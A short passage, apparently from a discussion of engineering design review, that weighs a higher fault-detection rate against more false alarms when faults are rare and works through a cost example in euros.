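Spreading the faults out also helps because engineers who expect a fault in every second design will probably look harder than usual. The balance between faults caught and false alarms also changes when faults are rare. Suppose the justification raises the share of faults found from 50% to 70% but also raises false alarms from 10% to 20% of sound designs. Among 100 real designs with five faults, the engineers would catch one more fault and question nine or ten more sound designs. At €500 each, the extra queries would cost about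 €4,750, which is worthwhile if the fault would have cost €50,000 later but not if it would have cost €2,000.
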